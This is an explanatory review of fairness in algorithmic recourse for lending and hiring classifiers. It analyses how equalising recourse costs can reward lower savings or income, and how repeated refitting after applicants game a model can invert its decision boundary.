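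| Data | Training | Recourse gap | Coverage | Difference in coverage, points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Ordinary | 0.026 | 65% | 20 | 51.4% |
| | Equal recourse | 0.013 | 77% | 12 | 51.1% |
| | Boxer and Neill | 0.007 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 51.1% |
| German credit | Ordinary | 0.018 | 98% | 1 | 40.8% |
| | Equal recourse | 0.012 | 96% | 3 | 41.4% |
| | Boxer and Neill | 0.007 | 99% | 0.5 | 42.9% |
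| Law school | Ordinary | 0.298 | 77% | 51 | 41.4% |
| | Equal recourse | 0.343 | 68% | 93 | 41.9% |
| | Boxer and Neill | 0.018 | 100% | 0 | 45.0% |

In the law school data, training for equal recourse widened the gap. It also left nearly all rejected students of one race with a route to acceptance, but almost none of the other race. In some runs, a group had no recourse costs left to average, so the gap could not be calculated. The criterion allows this because a classifier can remove a person with a high recourse cost from the average by leaving them with no recourse.

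Boxer and Neill's method did better on both recourse and coverage, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But even the ordinary classifiers were weak. In the mortgage simulation, all the classifiers did slightly worse than coin-tossing, so that test shows little about how much accuracy a lender would lose by making a useful model fairer. In the law school data, the ordinary classifier beat coin-tossing by 8.6 points and the fairer one by 5.

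Boxer and Neill also trained the law school classifier with one part of the fairness penalty at a time. Reducing average burden alone raised coverage to 98.5 per cent but left a recourse gap of 0.215. Balancing excess burden between the groups narrowed the gap to 0.065 but left more than a fifth of rejected students with no recourse. The full method therefore needs both parts. Each model took 12 hours to train, and the results depend on a causal model, which Boxer and Neill had to construct partly themselves for the law school data.

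### How often each group is rejected

Even when every rejected person has recourse, its average cost can hide how many people need it. *Who Pays for Fairness?* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. The classifier rejects 100 people from one group, whose recourse costs add up to 10, and 1,000 from the other, whose costs add up to 100. The average is 0.1 in both groups, so recourse is equal by this measure, although ten times as many people in the second group need it.

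Barrainkua and colleagues replace that average with the expected cost for a member of the group, whether or not the classifier rejects them. Since accepted people have a cost of zero, the formula for group s is

Cₛ = (average recourse cost of rejected members) × (1 − acceptance rate)

Their second measure, *social burden*, does the same for qualified people only, such as borrowers who would repay:

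Bₛ = (average recourse cost of rejected qualified members) × (1 − acceptance rate of qualified members)

Bₛ is zero when the classifier accepts everyone who is qualified. Rejected people who are not qualified don't affect it.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 600 would repay a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 500 | 250 |
| Their average recourse cost | 0.8 | 0.8 |
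| Rejected but would repay | 200 | 50 |
| Their average recourse cost | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rejection-weighted cost, C | 0.8 × 500/1,000 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 250/1,000 = 0.20 |
| Social burden, B | 0.5 × 200/600 = 0.167 | 0.4 × 50/600 = 0.033 |

The recourse gap is zero, but the expected cost of recourse is twice as high for a member of A. Among people who would repay, it is five times as high for a member of A.

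The difference can be much larger when one group's features are more spread out. In the earlier example of two income groups, cut-offs of 0 and −3.57 equalise recourse, but the lender rejects far more of the first group. The rejection-weighted cost is 0.40 for the first group and 0.03 for the second, so an average member of the first group bears more than 13 times the cost of an average member of the second.

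Barrainkua and colleagues applied the new measure to classifiers from von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, including two support vector machines designed for fair recourse. For these two, the average recourse cost per rejected person was similar in both groups, but the groups' costs differed widely once rejection rates were included. With an ordinary support vector machine, including rejection rates reversed the ranking of the groups, because the group with the lower cost per rejected person had many more rejections.

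This objection applies to the equal recourse criterion, but not to every method built on it. Sharma and colleagues' network already averages over whole groups, and so does the training formula that Gupta and colleagues printed. The weighted measure can also hide a difference in average cost that the older one would show. If a lender rejects 100 members of one group at a cost of 4 each and 400 members of another at a cost of 1 each, and both groups have 1,000 members, the weighted cost is 0.4 in both, even though the 100 may be unable to achieve recourse. It therefore makes sense to report the rejection rate and the average cost separately as well as their product.

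Social burden comes closest to measuring the harm that most needs correcting, since it counts only people who should not have been rejected. It is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because a lender can see whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the people it turned down would have.

### When other fairness corrections widen the gap

In *RAGUEL*, Haldar, Cunningham and Ferhatosmanoglu (2022) found that equalising acceptance rates did not equalise recourse in data on 30,000 credit card clients, although the rejection rate in Barrainkua and colleagues' formula might suggest that it would. They compared single and married people and divided the smaller average recourse cost by the larger, so a ratio of 1 means equality. They tested four standard corrections to a trained classifier's decisions, which equalise acceptance rates, false negatives, false positives, or a weighted combination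 of the last two.

| Correction | Average cost, single | Average cost, married | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | 5.84 | 0.76 |
| Equal acceptance rates | 6.02 | 2.84 | 0.47 |
| Equal false negatives | 6.24 | 3.19 | 0.51 |
| Equal false positives | 6.30 | 3.41 | 0.54 |
| Weighted combination | 6.30 | 2.66 | 0.42 |

All four made recourse less equal. Haldar and colleagues conclude that disadvantaged people would find it harder to improve their outcome, but in their own figures the average cost of recourse for single people fell by about a fifth. The ratio worsened because the cost for married people fell further. Whether that is a loss of fairness depends on whether one cares about the comparison between the groups or the effort the worse-off group faces. The size of the effect also needs checking, because equalising acceptance rates changed the decisions of only seven married clients,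 which seems too few to halve their average cost.

Haldar and colleagues' own method, RAGUEL, does not change the classifier. It ranks applicants by recourse cost and proposes small changes to selected members of the disadvantaged group, such as asking for a slightly smaller loan, until the ranking is more balanced. This raised the ratio to 0.88. The method measures the recourse cost that remains after applicants have made those changes, so part of the gain comes from work the disadvantaged group has already done.

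A correction can also equalise decisions by making both groups worse off. In Barrainkua and colleagues' tests on Give Me Some Credit, an ordinary neural network accepted about 30 per cent of qualified people in one age group and 63 per cent in the other. A correction designed to equalise those rates lowered them to about 25 and 26 per cent. The social burden on the worse-off group rose with all three methods of generating advice, although results varied a good deal between runs.

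In other experiments, though, methods that do not target recourse narrowed the recourse gap. On the income data, Sharma and colleagues tested four methods meant to make a classifier's predictions fairer, and the gap fell from 0.68 to between 0.16 and 0.23. In Boxer and Neill's law school data, training a classifier to equalise error rates cut the gap from 0.298 to 0.071, while training it to reduce the recourse gap directly had widened it.

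The timing of the correction may explain some of this disagreement. The methods that narrowed the gap changed the training data or the training itself, so they could alter how much weight the classifier gave each feature. Haldar and colleagues' four corrections and the one Barrainkua and colleagues tested changed decisions after training. But Cavus and Yardimci's reweighting, which was also applied before training, widened the gap, so a lender would have to measure the effect on recourse in its own data.

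## How can equal recourse reward a worse feature?

The recourse gap doesn't depend on what rejected applicants would have to do to be accepted, or on whether doing it would make them better borrowers. A lender can therefore close the gap with a rule that rewards some applicants for saving or earning less. This can happen in a single round of training, before anyone has responded to the new rule.

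### Improvement, gaming and worsening

A rejected applicant who gets the loan after taking a better-paid job has made an *improvement*, because both her score and her true chance of repaying have risen. *Gaming* raises the score without changing the true chance of repaying. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. *Worsening* lowers the true chance of repaying. In the simplest case, a rule counts savings against applicants, so someone can qualify by emptying her savings account.

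Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, put this formally. Let Y be 1 if the person repays and 0 if she defaults, and suppose she changes her features from x to x′ in response to the classifier. Then

improvement = (expected Y if she changes to x′, given that she started at x) − (expected Y at x)

If an applicant's chance of repaying starts at 70 per cent, a change that raises it to 80 per cent scores 0.1, and one that lowers it to 60 per cent scores −0.1. Miller and colleagues say that a classifier encourages improvement if the average score over everyone is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Their "gaming" therefore includes harmful changes as well as useless ones. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, distinguish manipulable features, which people can change without affecting the true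 outcome, from improvable features, where a change can raise or lower it.

Knowing which feature changed isn't always enough to tell whether an applicant has become a safer or riskier borrower. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that people often alter a visible feature by changing something the lender cannot see. An applicant's credit score can rise because she starts paying bills on time or because she opens dummy accounts. Similarly, an applicant who spends her savings on a holiday has probably become a riskier borrower, but one who uses them to pay off an expensive card debt may have become a safer one.

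Worsening can also occur when the classifier gives no feature a negative weight. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the classifier uses only a signal of quality, but people can change both the signal and one of the causes of quality. If changing the two together is easier, people raise both and the classifier encourages improvement. By the same formula, if raising one makes it harder to raise the other, people raise the signal and let the cause decline. An applicant who spends her savings on a service that promises to raise her credit score might be doing this.

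Methods that look for the easiest way to change a prediction don't distinguish between these cases. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. The easiest advice for a rejected visitor to follow may be to take cough drops, which changes the prediction without affecting the infection.

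### Distance without direction

Gupta and colleagues measure the effort of recourse as a distance, which is the same in both directions. Reducing savings by $1,000 therefore counts as the same effort as increasing them by $1,000, although reducing them is usually far easier. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) places equal recourse among notions of fairness concerned with improvement or recourse, but the distance formula does not include the true outcome.

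The two-group example shows that a rule can satisfy equal recourse whichever direction rejected applicants have to move. With cut-offs at the group means, 0 for A and 1 for B, rejected applicants are on average 0.798 from acceptance in both groups. Suppose the lender reverses the rule and accepts people below the same cut-offs. It now rejects the upper half of each group, and because the normal curve is symmetric, the average distance is again 0.798 in both. Both rules satisfy equal recourse perfectly, but under the second a rejected applicant has to lower her score to be accepted.

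Sometimes the criterion even favours the reversed rule. Suppose the lender uses a shared cut-off of 1.5:

| Rule | Average distance, A | Average distance, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept scores of 1.5 and above | 1.639 | 1.009 | 0.630 |
| Accept scores below 1.5 | 0.439 | 0.641 | 0.202 |

Reversing the rule cuts the gap by two-thirds. If the people who score 1.5 or more are exactly the ones who would repay, the reversed rule also gets every lending decision wrong.

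Only the accuracy term in the training formula discourages such a reversal. The margin term of Gupta and colleagues' support vector machine, ½‖w‖², is the same for w and −w, and only νΣεᵢ, the penalty for violations, depends on who repaid. In their experiments ν was 10 and λ was at most 100, so removing one unit of the gap lowered the formula's value at most as much as avoiding ten violations of size 1. With at least 800 people in each training set, reversing a useful classifier would add hundreds of violations. A complete reversal in one round is therefore unlikely while the repayment records are informative, though those records change once applicants adapt and the lender refits the classifier.

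### Why a weight can turn negative

A partial tilt of the boundary can meet much less resistance. For a linear classifier, the reason follows directly from Gupta and colleagues' definition of the gap.

A rejected applicant with features x is at distance −(w·x + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary, and a group's average distance is that of its average rejected applicant. Call these average applicants m_A and m_B, and let d = m_B − m_A. When one group's average distance is subtracted from the other's, b cancels:

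recourse gap = |w·d| / ‖w‖

The gap is zero only if w·d = 0, which means that the differences between the two average rejected applicants, each multiplied by its weight, add up to zero.

Suppose every feature is coded so that a higher value is better, and A's rejected members average lower than B's on every feature. All the entries of d are then positive. If no weight is negative, w·d can be zero only if every weight is zero, in which case the rule ignores the features. Any other rule with a zero gap must give at least one feature a negative weight, so an applicant can raise her score by lowering that feature.

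Take four past borrowers, with income and savings in thousands of dollars:

| Group | Income | Savings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | Defaulted |
| A | 50 | 20 | Repaid |
| B | 40 | 20 | Defaulted |
| B | 60 | 30 | Repaid |

An accurate classifier rejects the two applicants who defaulted, so d = (10, 10). A zero gap requires 10w₁ + 10w₂ = 0, so w must be proportional to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). With (1, −1), the classifier rewards applicants for cutting their savings, and with (−1, 1), it rewards them for cutting their income.

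An ordinary support vector machine trained on these four people accepts anyone with an income of at least 45 and ignores savings. Adding Gupta and colleagues' penalty, with averages taken over rejected applicants as in their definition, has this effect:

| λ | Rule for acceptance | Distance, A | Distance, B | Gap | Width of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | income ≥ 45 | 15.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
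| 0.01 | 2 × income − savings ≥ 70 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |
| 0.02 or more | income − savings ≥ 25 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0 | 7.07 |

The values of λ are small because the features are in thousands of dollars and are not standardised. All three rules classify all four borrowers correctly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer the first here. The tilt's only drawback is a narrower margin. Accuracy does rule out the weights (−1, 1). A rule that accepts people whose savings minus income is at least −25 also has a gap of zero, but it approves both borrowers who defaulted and rejects both who repaid.

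Suppose a new applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 20. She needs to earn 5 more to qualify under the ordinary rule, but under the last rule in the table she can spend 5 of her savings instead. Under that rule, someone with an income of 30 and savings of 5 already qualifies, despite having less of both.

### What the applicant would do

Chen and colleagues work out the least-effort response to a linear classifier. When changing one feature doesn't affect how hard it is to change another, the applicant changes each feature in the direction of its weight, and changes it more if it is easy to change. If income and savings are equally hard to change, the applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 20 raises her income by 2.5 and cuts her savings by 2.5. If changing savings takes half as much effort as an equal change in income, she raises her income by 1 and cuts her savings by 4.

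Whether this counts as worsening depends on the net effect on her chance of repaying. Suppose each extra thousand of income or savings adds one percentage point to that chance. The first response leaves it unchanged, so it is gaming. The second lowers it by 3 points, and spending 5 thousand of her savings without earning more lowers it by 5 points. A negative weight on savings always rewards lower savings, but an applicant who responds mainly by earning more can still become a better borrower.

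Links between the features can make that better response harder. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes people who save 30 per cent of their salary while looking for a home, so a raise of about $10,000 automatically adds $3,000 to their savings. The extra savings bring an applicant closer to approval if both features have positive weights, but they cancel part of the raise under the rule that subtracts savings from income. An applicant who is 5 short under that rule would have to earn about 7.1 more instead of 5, unless she stopped saving.

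Gupta and colleagues report the gap and the accuracy of their classifiers but not the fitted weights, so their results don't show how often a weight turned negative. The condition forces a negative weight only when one group is lower on every feature. In the earlier example where both groups' rejected members had the same average credit score, relying on credit scores alone closed the gap. If A is lower on income but higher on length of employment, positive weights on both can close it too. With dozens of features, as in the German credit data, a lender will often have such options. Training might still produce a negative weight, because one may fit the repayment records better.

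### Three reasons the tilt may differ

The condition w·d = 0 assumes a fixed list of rejected applicants, but that list depends on w. If we add to the example a fifth borrower, a member of B with an income of 60 and savings of 50 who repaid, the ordinary rule accepts him. The rule that closes the gap between the two defaulters rejects him because his savings are too high. Including him among B's rejected applicants moves their average from (40, 20) to (50, 35), and the gap reopens. With the new list, a zero gap needs weights proportional to (5, −4). A cut-off of 145 on that scale rejects the same three people, so the list stops changing. The weight on savings is still negative, though less so than before, and the fifth borrower could now qualify by cutting his savings from 50 to 38.75.

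Gupta and colleagues' printed training formula averages over whole groups, which weakens the condition further. When the groups have different rejection rates, b no longer cancels, so training can reduce the penalised quantity partly by shifting the cut-off. In the four-borrower example, the lender rejects half of each group, so the printed formula leads to the same rules and just needs twice the λ to reach them.

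A finite penalty may also tilt the boundary only part of the way. In the second row of the table, the gap is a little under half its original size, and savings have a negative weight half the size of income's positive weight. The weight on savings started at zero in this example, so any positive λ made it negative. If the ordinary classifier had given savings a large positive weight, a small penalty would only have reduced that weight, and the applicant would still have gained by saving more, though less than before.

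### When a negative weight is harmless

A lender would expect a negative weight on debt, since paying off debt usually makes someone a safer borrower. Negative weights can also be harmless when features overlap. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two measurements, where one is the quantity of interest plus a disturbance and the other is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the quantity exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1), the same weights that equalised recourse between the four borrowers.

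A feature that helps in this way without being predictive itself is called a *suppressor variable*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a model predicting the disease may need to subtract the part due to age.

In lending, the first measurement could be an applicant's bank balance and the second the part she borrowed from relatives. The model would give the borrowed part a negative weight to isolate her own savings. If she repays her relatives, both numbers fall by the same amount and her score stays the same. She can raise her score only by hiding the loan, which is gaming.

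To find out whether equal recourse caused a negative weight, a lender would have to compare the classifier with one trained without the penalty. It would also need to know how repayment changes when people change the feature.

### How a few outliers can move the boundary

Guldogan and colleagues point out in *Equal Improvability* that one rejected person who needs an effort of M can raise the recourse gap by M/n, where n is the number of people in the average. For example, one person who needs an effort of 50 can add about 0.5 to the average of a group with 100 rejected members.

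In their experiment, the 5 per cent of outliers that rotated the equal-recourse boundary were all in one group, far below everyone else on the second of two features. Half of the other people were qualified, and the qualified and unqualified people formed well-separated clusters. Guldogan and colleagues compared the classifiers worked out with and without the outliers, measuring both on the other people alone:

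| Equal-recourse classifier | Error rate | Recourse gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out without outliers | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Worked out with outliers | 0.020 | 0.291 |

The second classifier closed the recourse gap between the two groups with the outliers included, which opened a gap between the groups' ordinary members. Equal improvability counts people rather than measuring distances, so outliers hardly affect it. A classifier built to satisfy it kept an error rate of 0.001 with the outliers present.

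In this experiment, the decision boundary rotates, but the classifier doesn't reward a worse feature. Before the outliers are added, the average unqualified person is at (1, −6) in one group and (−1, −2) in the other. The first group is higher on one feature and lower on the other, so positive weights in the ratio 2 to 1 close the gap. If the outliers enlarge the first group by 5 per cent, its average moves to about (0.8, −7.3) and the ratio becomes roughly 2.9 to 1, with both weights still positive. These ratios come from the cluster averages and don't exactly reproduce the published error and gap.

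If the added cluster had been more extreme, centred at (−22, −20) instead of (−1, −20), the first group's average would have fallen below the second's on both features, and closing the gap would have required a negative weight. A lender with a few applicants in very deep financial trouble could face the same problem, even if positive weights can balance the features of most rejected people in the two groups.

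### A parallel case in hiring

Other fairness criteria can also change which features a classifier rewards. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer that had hired men at a much higher rate than women. The data recorded work experience and hair length. Women had longer hair, but hair length had played no part in past hiring. Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint.

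The classifier nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long-haired applicants over short-haired ones with considerably more experience. *FlipTest* (2019) reports fitted weights of 1.4 for hair length and 1.2 for work experience. The classifier hired some men because of their long hair and rejected some well-qualified women with short hair.

A covariance of zero requires w·d = 0, as equal recourse does, but d is now the difference between the averages of all men and all women, not just those rejected. Women had less experience and longer hair, so the two differences could cancel with both weights positive. An applicant could gain by growing her hair, which is gaming because it doesn't affect how well she would do the job. If women had been lower on both features, this criterion too would have required a negative weight.

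Lipton and colleagues suggest using a separate cut-off for each group. This keeps the original weights, so it creates no new reward for long hair or lower savings. Separate cut-offs can still weaken the incentive to improve. In a simulation in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), a firm that ignored how applicants would respond set a much lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates. Many members of that group then met the cut-off without changing anything, others met it by gaming, and fewer improved than when the firm had no fairness constraint. A firm that anticipated the responses set higher cut-offs, and more of the group became qualified.

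## How can repeated adaptation invert the boundary?

In a single round of training, equalising recourse is unlikely to reverse a useful classifier, because the reversed classifier would fit the repayment records poorly. This holds only while applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. When rejected applicants change their features to suit the classifier, and the lender retrains it on the repayment records that follow, a reversed classifier can start to fit the records better.

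### The loop

A lender that refits its classifier repeats four steps:

1. It deploys the classifier and accepts or rejects each applicant.
2. Rejected applicants change their features and apply again, alongside newcomers.
3. The lender sees which of the people it accepted repay.
4. It trains the classifier again on the new records, with the penalty on the recourse gap, and deploys the result.

This loop is separate from the rounds inside Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, which retrain the classifier on one fixed set of records. Each run of the algorithm trains a new classifier without using the one from the previous pass through the loop, so the training doesn't take into account which side of the boundary the lender used to accept.

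*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes a similar protocol, in which the decision-maker announces a rule in every round and each applicant sees it before choosing which features to report. Much of the research it surveys assumes that changing features never changes a person's true outcome, which amounts to treating every response as gaming. Avasarala and colleagues warn that gaming makes deployed models steadily less accurate, and that repeated redesigns turn recourse into "moving goalposts". Under some conditions, the redesigns also invert the boundary, so that the model accepts applicants on the side it used to reject.

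### One example with three endings

Suppose a lender judges applicants by a single score. Ten applicants score 6 and would repay, and ten score 4 and would default. The lender accepts anyone who scores 5 or above, which classifies all twenty correctly. The ten rejected applicants then raise their scores enough to be accepted. After seeing whether they repay, the lender looks for the most accurate rule with one cut-off.

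| What the ten rejected applicants do | New score | Outcome | Rule after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to the cut-off | 5 | Default | Accept 5.5 and above |
| Overshoot | 7 | Default | Accept below 6.5 |
| Become better borrowers | 5 | Repay | Accept everyone |

In the first ending, any cut-off between 5 and 6 separates the defaulters from the repayers, and a support vector machine would choose the midpoint. If the next ten defaulters rise exactly to 5.5, the cut-off moves to 5.75, then to 5.875, and so on towards 6. A newcomer who scores 4 needs to gain 1 point at the start and almost 2 eventually. The rule becomes stricter but never reverses, because the defaulters' scores always stay below the repayers'. *Towards Robust Model Evolution with Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also reports that the boundary shifts to a higher standard in the early rounds.

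In the second ending, the defaulters now score higher than the repayers. Accepting everyone below 6.5 again classifies all twenty correctly, while any rule that favours higher scores makes at least ten mistakes. An applicant who scores 7 can now get the loan by losing a little over half a point. If she does it by missing a payment, she may also become less likely to repay. A newcomer who scores 4 and would default is accepted without changing anything.

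In the third ending, all twenty repay, so the lender has no reason to reject any of them. If ten newcomers then arrive with scores of 4 and default, the midpoint cut-off drops by half a point to 4.5, because people who score 5 now repay. Applicants still gain by raising their scores.

### What a reversal needs

The second ending depends on three conditions. Applicants have to be gaming, raising their scores without becoming more likely to repay. They have to overshoot the cut-off by enough to score higher than the people who do repay. And the lender has to use a model whose weights can change sign.

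The boundary can invert even if only some of the defaulters overshoot. If m of the ten defaulters jump to 7 and the others stay at 4, the original rule makes m mistakes and the reversed rule makes 10 − m, so the reversed rule is more accurate once six have jumped. Logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities from a weighted sum, reverses once seven have jumped. With one feature, its weight turns negative when the defaulters' average score, 4 + 0.3m, exceeds the repayers' average of 6.

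An applicant who knows the rule and wants only to be accepted would stop at the cut-off. Podimata distinguishes this applicant from one who values the score itself, as a borrower might if a higher score brought a lower interest rate. That borrower would keep raising her score for as long as the gain outweighed the effort. People also follow advice imprecisely. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who is told to raise a credit score by 50 points and might raise it by 40 or 60. Others may aim above the cut-off because they expect it to rise. When applicants compete for a limited number of loans, widespread recourse can move the cut-off even if the scoring model stays the same, as *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) points out.

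The repayers in the example stay at 6 because the lender has already accepted them, so the defaulters can overtake them. If everyone valued a higher score for its own sake, the repayers would climb too, and a reversal would be less likely.

Keeping old records also slows a reversal. If the lender adds the twenty original records to the twenty from the second ending, it has twenty repayers at 6, ten defaulters at 4 and ten more defaulters at 7. The original rule and the reversed one each make ten mistakes on these records. A model with two cut-offs, or a curved boundary in two dimensions, could avoid all the mistakes by accepting only scores between 5 and 6.5. Applicants below that band would then gain by raising their scores, and those above it by lowering them.

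The reversal may not last. Under the reversed rule, twenty newcomers like the original applicants would all be accepted, and the ten who scored 4 would default. A lender that refitted on these newcomers alone would go back to accepting scores of 5 and above. The reversal is more likely to last if people who have already adapted make up most of the data. But these people could also undo it by changing their scores again. If the defaulters at 7 dropped to just below 6.5, the lender would tighten the reversed rule to about 6.25, but if they dropped to 5, the lender would favour high scores again.

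People can also end up worse off without refitting. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) describes earlier work by Bechavod and colleagues on people who cannot see the rule and infer it from the results of others in their group. When groups differ in certain ways, the decision-maker's optimal rule can lead people to make changes that worsen their true outcomes.

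### What the recourse penalty adds

The second ending did not involve a recourse penalty, so refitting alone can reverse a classifier. The penalty does not counteract this, because it does not depend on the classifier's direction. It can also cause a reversal when ordinary refitting would not.

Suppose four of the ten defaulters, two from each group, overshoot to 7. The other three defaulters in group B reach only 4.8, and the other three in group A stay at 4. The ten repayers still score 6.

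| Rule | Mistakes | Average distance, A | Average distance, B | Recourse gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 5.4 and above | 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Accept below 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A lender that cares only about accuracy keeps the upper rule, but one that also penalises the recourse gap by more than 2.5 mistakes per point prefers the lower rule. Reversing the rule would have added twenty mistakes before anyone adapted, but now adds only two. The break-even penalty would be different for a support vector machine, which counts the size of each violation as well as the number, but the penalty would still have less added error to outweigh as gaming spread.

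Gupta and colleagues' method for black boxes can also favour the reversed rule, because it gives less weight to rejected applicants who are far from the boundary. Suppose four defaulters overshoot to 7, one reaches 4.8 and five stay at 4. Ordinary training again puts the cut-off at 5.4 and makes four mistakes, while the reversed rule makes six. The method then gives the applicant at 4.8 a weight of 1 and each of the five at 4 a weight of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

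The reversed rule's six mistakes now count as only 3.1, because five of them concern people with reduced weights. The original rule's four mistakes still count as 4, because they are all defaulters the lender accepted, and accepted people keep their full weight. The lender therefore gets the reversed rule when it retrains with these weights. The method has discounted the applicants furthest below the cut-off, who were the best evidence that low scores go with default.

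### A published demonstration

Bell and colleagues tested Gupta and colleagues' in-processing method as a possible remedy for unfair recourse, planning to compare it with their own. In one experiment, the boundary slowly moved until it was "completely inverse", and applicants had to worsen their features to be accepted. Bell and colleagues therefore left the method out of their main comparison and put its results in an appendix.

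They used the simulation that Fonseca and colleagues built. At each step, a model scores all the applicants and accepts a fixed number of the highest scorers, who then leave. The lowest accepted score becomes the cut-off. Everyone else receives advice on the easiest way to reach it, some act on the advice, and newcomers join before the next step.

The applicants are synthetic and have two features. Half belong to an advantaged group and half to a disadvantaged one. Each group has some strong applicants, who are equally strong in both groups, and some weaker ones. The weaker members of the disadvantaged group start between 0 and 3 standard deviations below the weaker members of the advantaged group. Applicants close to the cut-off are more likely to change their features, and the size of the change is partly random, so they can fall short of the target or overshoot it.

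The main experiments started with 1,000 applicants and ran for 20 steps, with 100 places and 100 newcomers at each step. Bell and colleagues ran most methods 100 times, but ran Gupta and colleagues' method only 10 times because it was slow.

The paper shows the boundary from one run at steps 0, 5 and 15. At step 0, a rejected applicant had to raise the first feature to be accepted. By step 15, she had to lower both features. If the features were savings and credit score, the rule would have rewarded her for running down her savings and damaging her credit score. The paper does not give the step at which the direction changed.

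The appendix also reports how much effort recourse took in each group. Bell and colleagues add up the effort of people who were accepted after an earlier rejection, average it within each group, and divide the disadvantaged group's average by the advantaged group's. A ratio of 1 means equal effort. Without any correction, the ratio ranged from 0.942 to 1.640. With Gupta and colleagues' method, it was:

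| Starting disadvantage, standard deviations | Both groups try equally hard | Advantaged group tries harder | Disadvantaged group tries harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 ± 0.024 | 0.925 ± 0.025 | 1.036 ± 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.736 ± 0.150 | 0.710 ± 0.063 | 0.938 ± 0.332 |
| 2 | 0.035 ± 0.224 | 0.385 ± 0.090 | 0.504 ± 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.936 ± 1.429 | −0.021 ± 0.195 | −0.623 ± 0.696 |

The ratio can be negative because Bell and colleagues define effort as the improvement in a person's score, which is negative for someone accepted after their score falls. A negative ratio in a single run therefore suggests that successful applicants in one group had, on average, lowered their scores. If both groups had done so, the ratio would be positive, so a positive ratio does not rule out a reversal. The 0.936 in the bottom row looks almost fair, but its uncertainty is larger than the figure itself.

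Neither of the two negative averages is clearly below zero, given the uncertainty, but the broader pattern is clearer. The method kept the ratio close to 1 when the groups started out the same, and its results became more erratic as the starting disadvantage grew. One would expect this if the penalty is responsible, because it has more to correct when the groups differ more.

Still, the experiment does not establish the cause. The simulation allows overshooting and lets the boundary rotate, but it does not model loans, repayment or default. "Worse" therefore means a lower feature value, not a lower chance of repaying, and there is no way to tell whether the applicants were gaming the classifier or improving.

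The paper also does not describe the labels used to refit the classifier. In Fonseca and colleagues' earlier experiments, the labels were random, so the features carried no information about the outcome. If Bell and colleagues used similar labels here, accuracy would have barely constrained the boundary, and the reversal would be weaker evidence of what would happen to a lender with informative records.

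Bell and colleagues also did not report what happens when the same classifier is refitted without the penalty. The nearest comparison is another method they tested, counterfactual data augmentation, which adds versions of rejected applicants' records altered so that they would have been accepted, then retrains the classifier. Under this method the ratio stayed between 0.994 and 1.237 in all twelve settings, which suggests that retraining alone was not enough to reverse the boundary. But the altered records also add information to the training data about which direction used to lead to acceptance, so they may have prevented a reversal that plain refitting would have allowed.

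Three members of the team mention the problem again in *The Game Of Recourse* (Bell, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2024), which presents a web application for running the simulation with different groups, behaviour and fairness methods. They write that "under some settings" Gupta and colleagues' method can make applicants behave irrationally by trying to lower their features. The behaviour is in fact rational, since the rule rewards it. This second report makes it less likely that the reversal was a quirk of one run, but it is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same researchers and the same model of behaviour.

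Evidence from real applicants would be hard to get. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset that records how people responded to recourse advice, and none of the standard credit datasets tracks rejected borrowers across repeated applications.

### Leaving the classifier alone

If refitting causes the reversal, one response is to equalise people's prospects without moving the boundary. Gumucio and Zhang (2026) do this in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* with SCARF, a method that keeps the classifier fixed and plans a series of changes for each person. They have in mind organisations that can help people make the changes, such as workforce programmes that offer training and career advice to job seekers who do not meet an employer's criteria.

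SCARF divides features into those a person can improve directly, those that change as a result, and those that cannot change. A causal model estimates how each step of a plan would affect the person's other features, and a second model predicts how their file will change before the next decision. The total cost of all plans, across all people and periods, must stay within a budget.

The plans have two fairness targets. The short-term target is an equal acceptance rate for both groups at each decision, and the long-term target is similar feature distributions. Gumucio and Zhang measure the difference between these distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

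They also prove that spreading effort over several periods is never worse than leaving it all to the last one, assuming that more effort never hurts and that each extra unit helps no more than the one before. In experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, SCARF balanced the two targets better than the alternatives they tried, while repeating one-off recourse advice could make unfairness build up.

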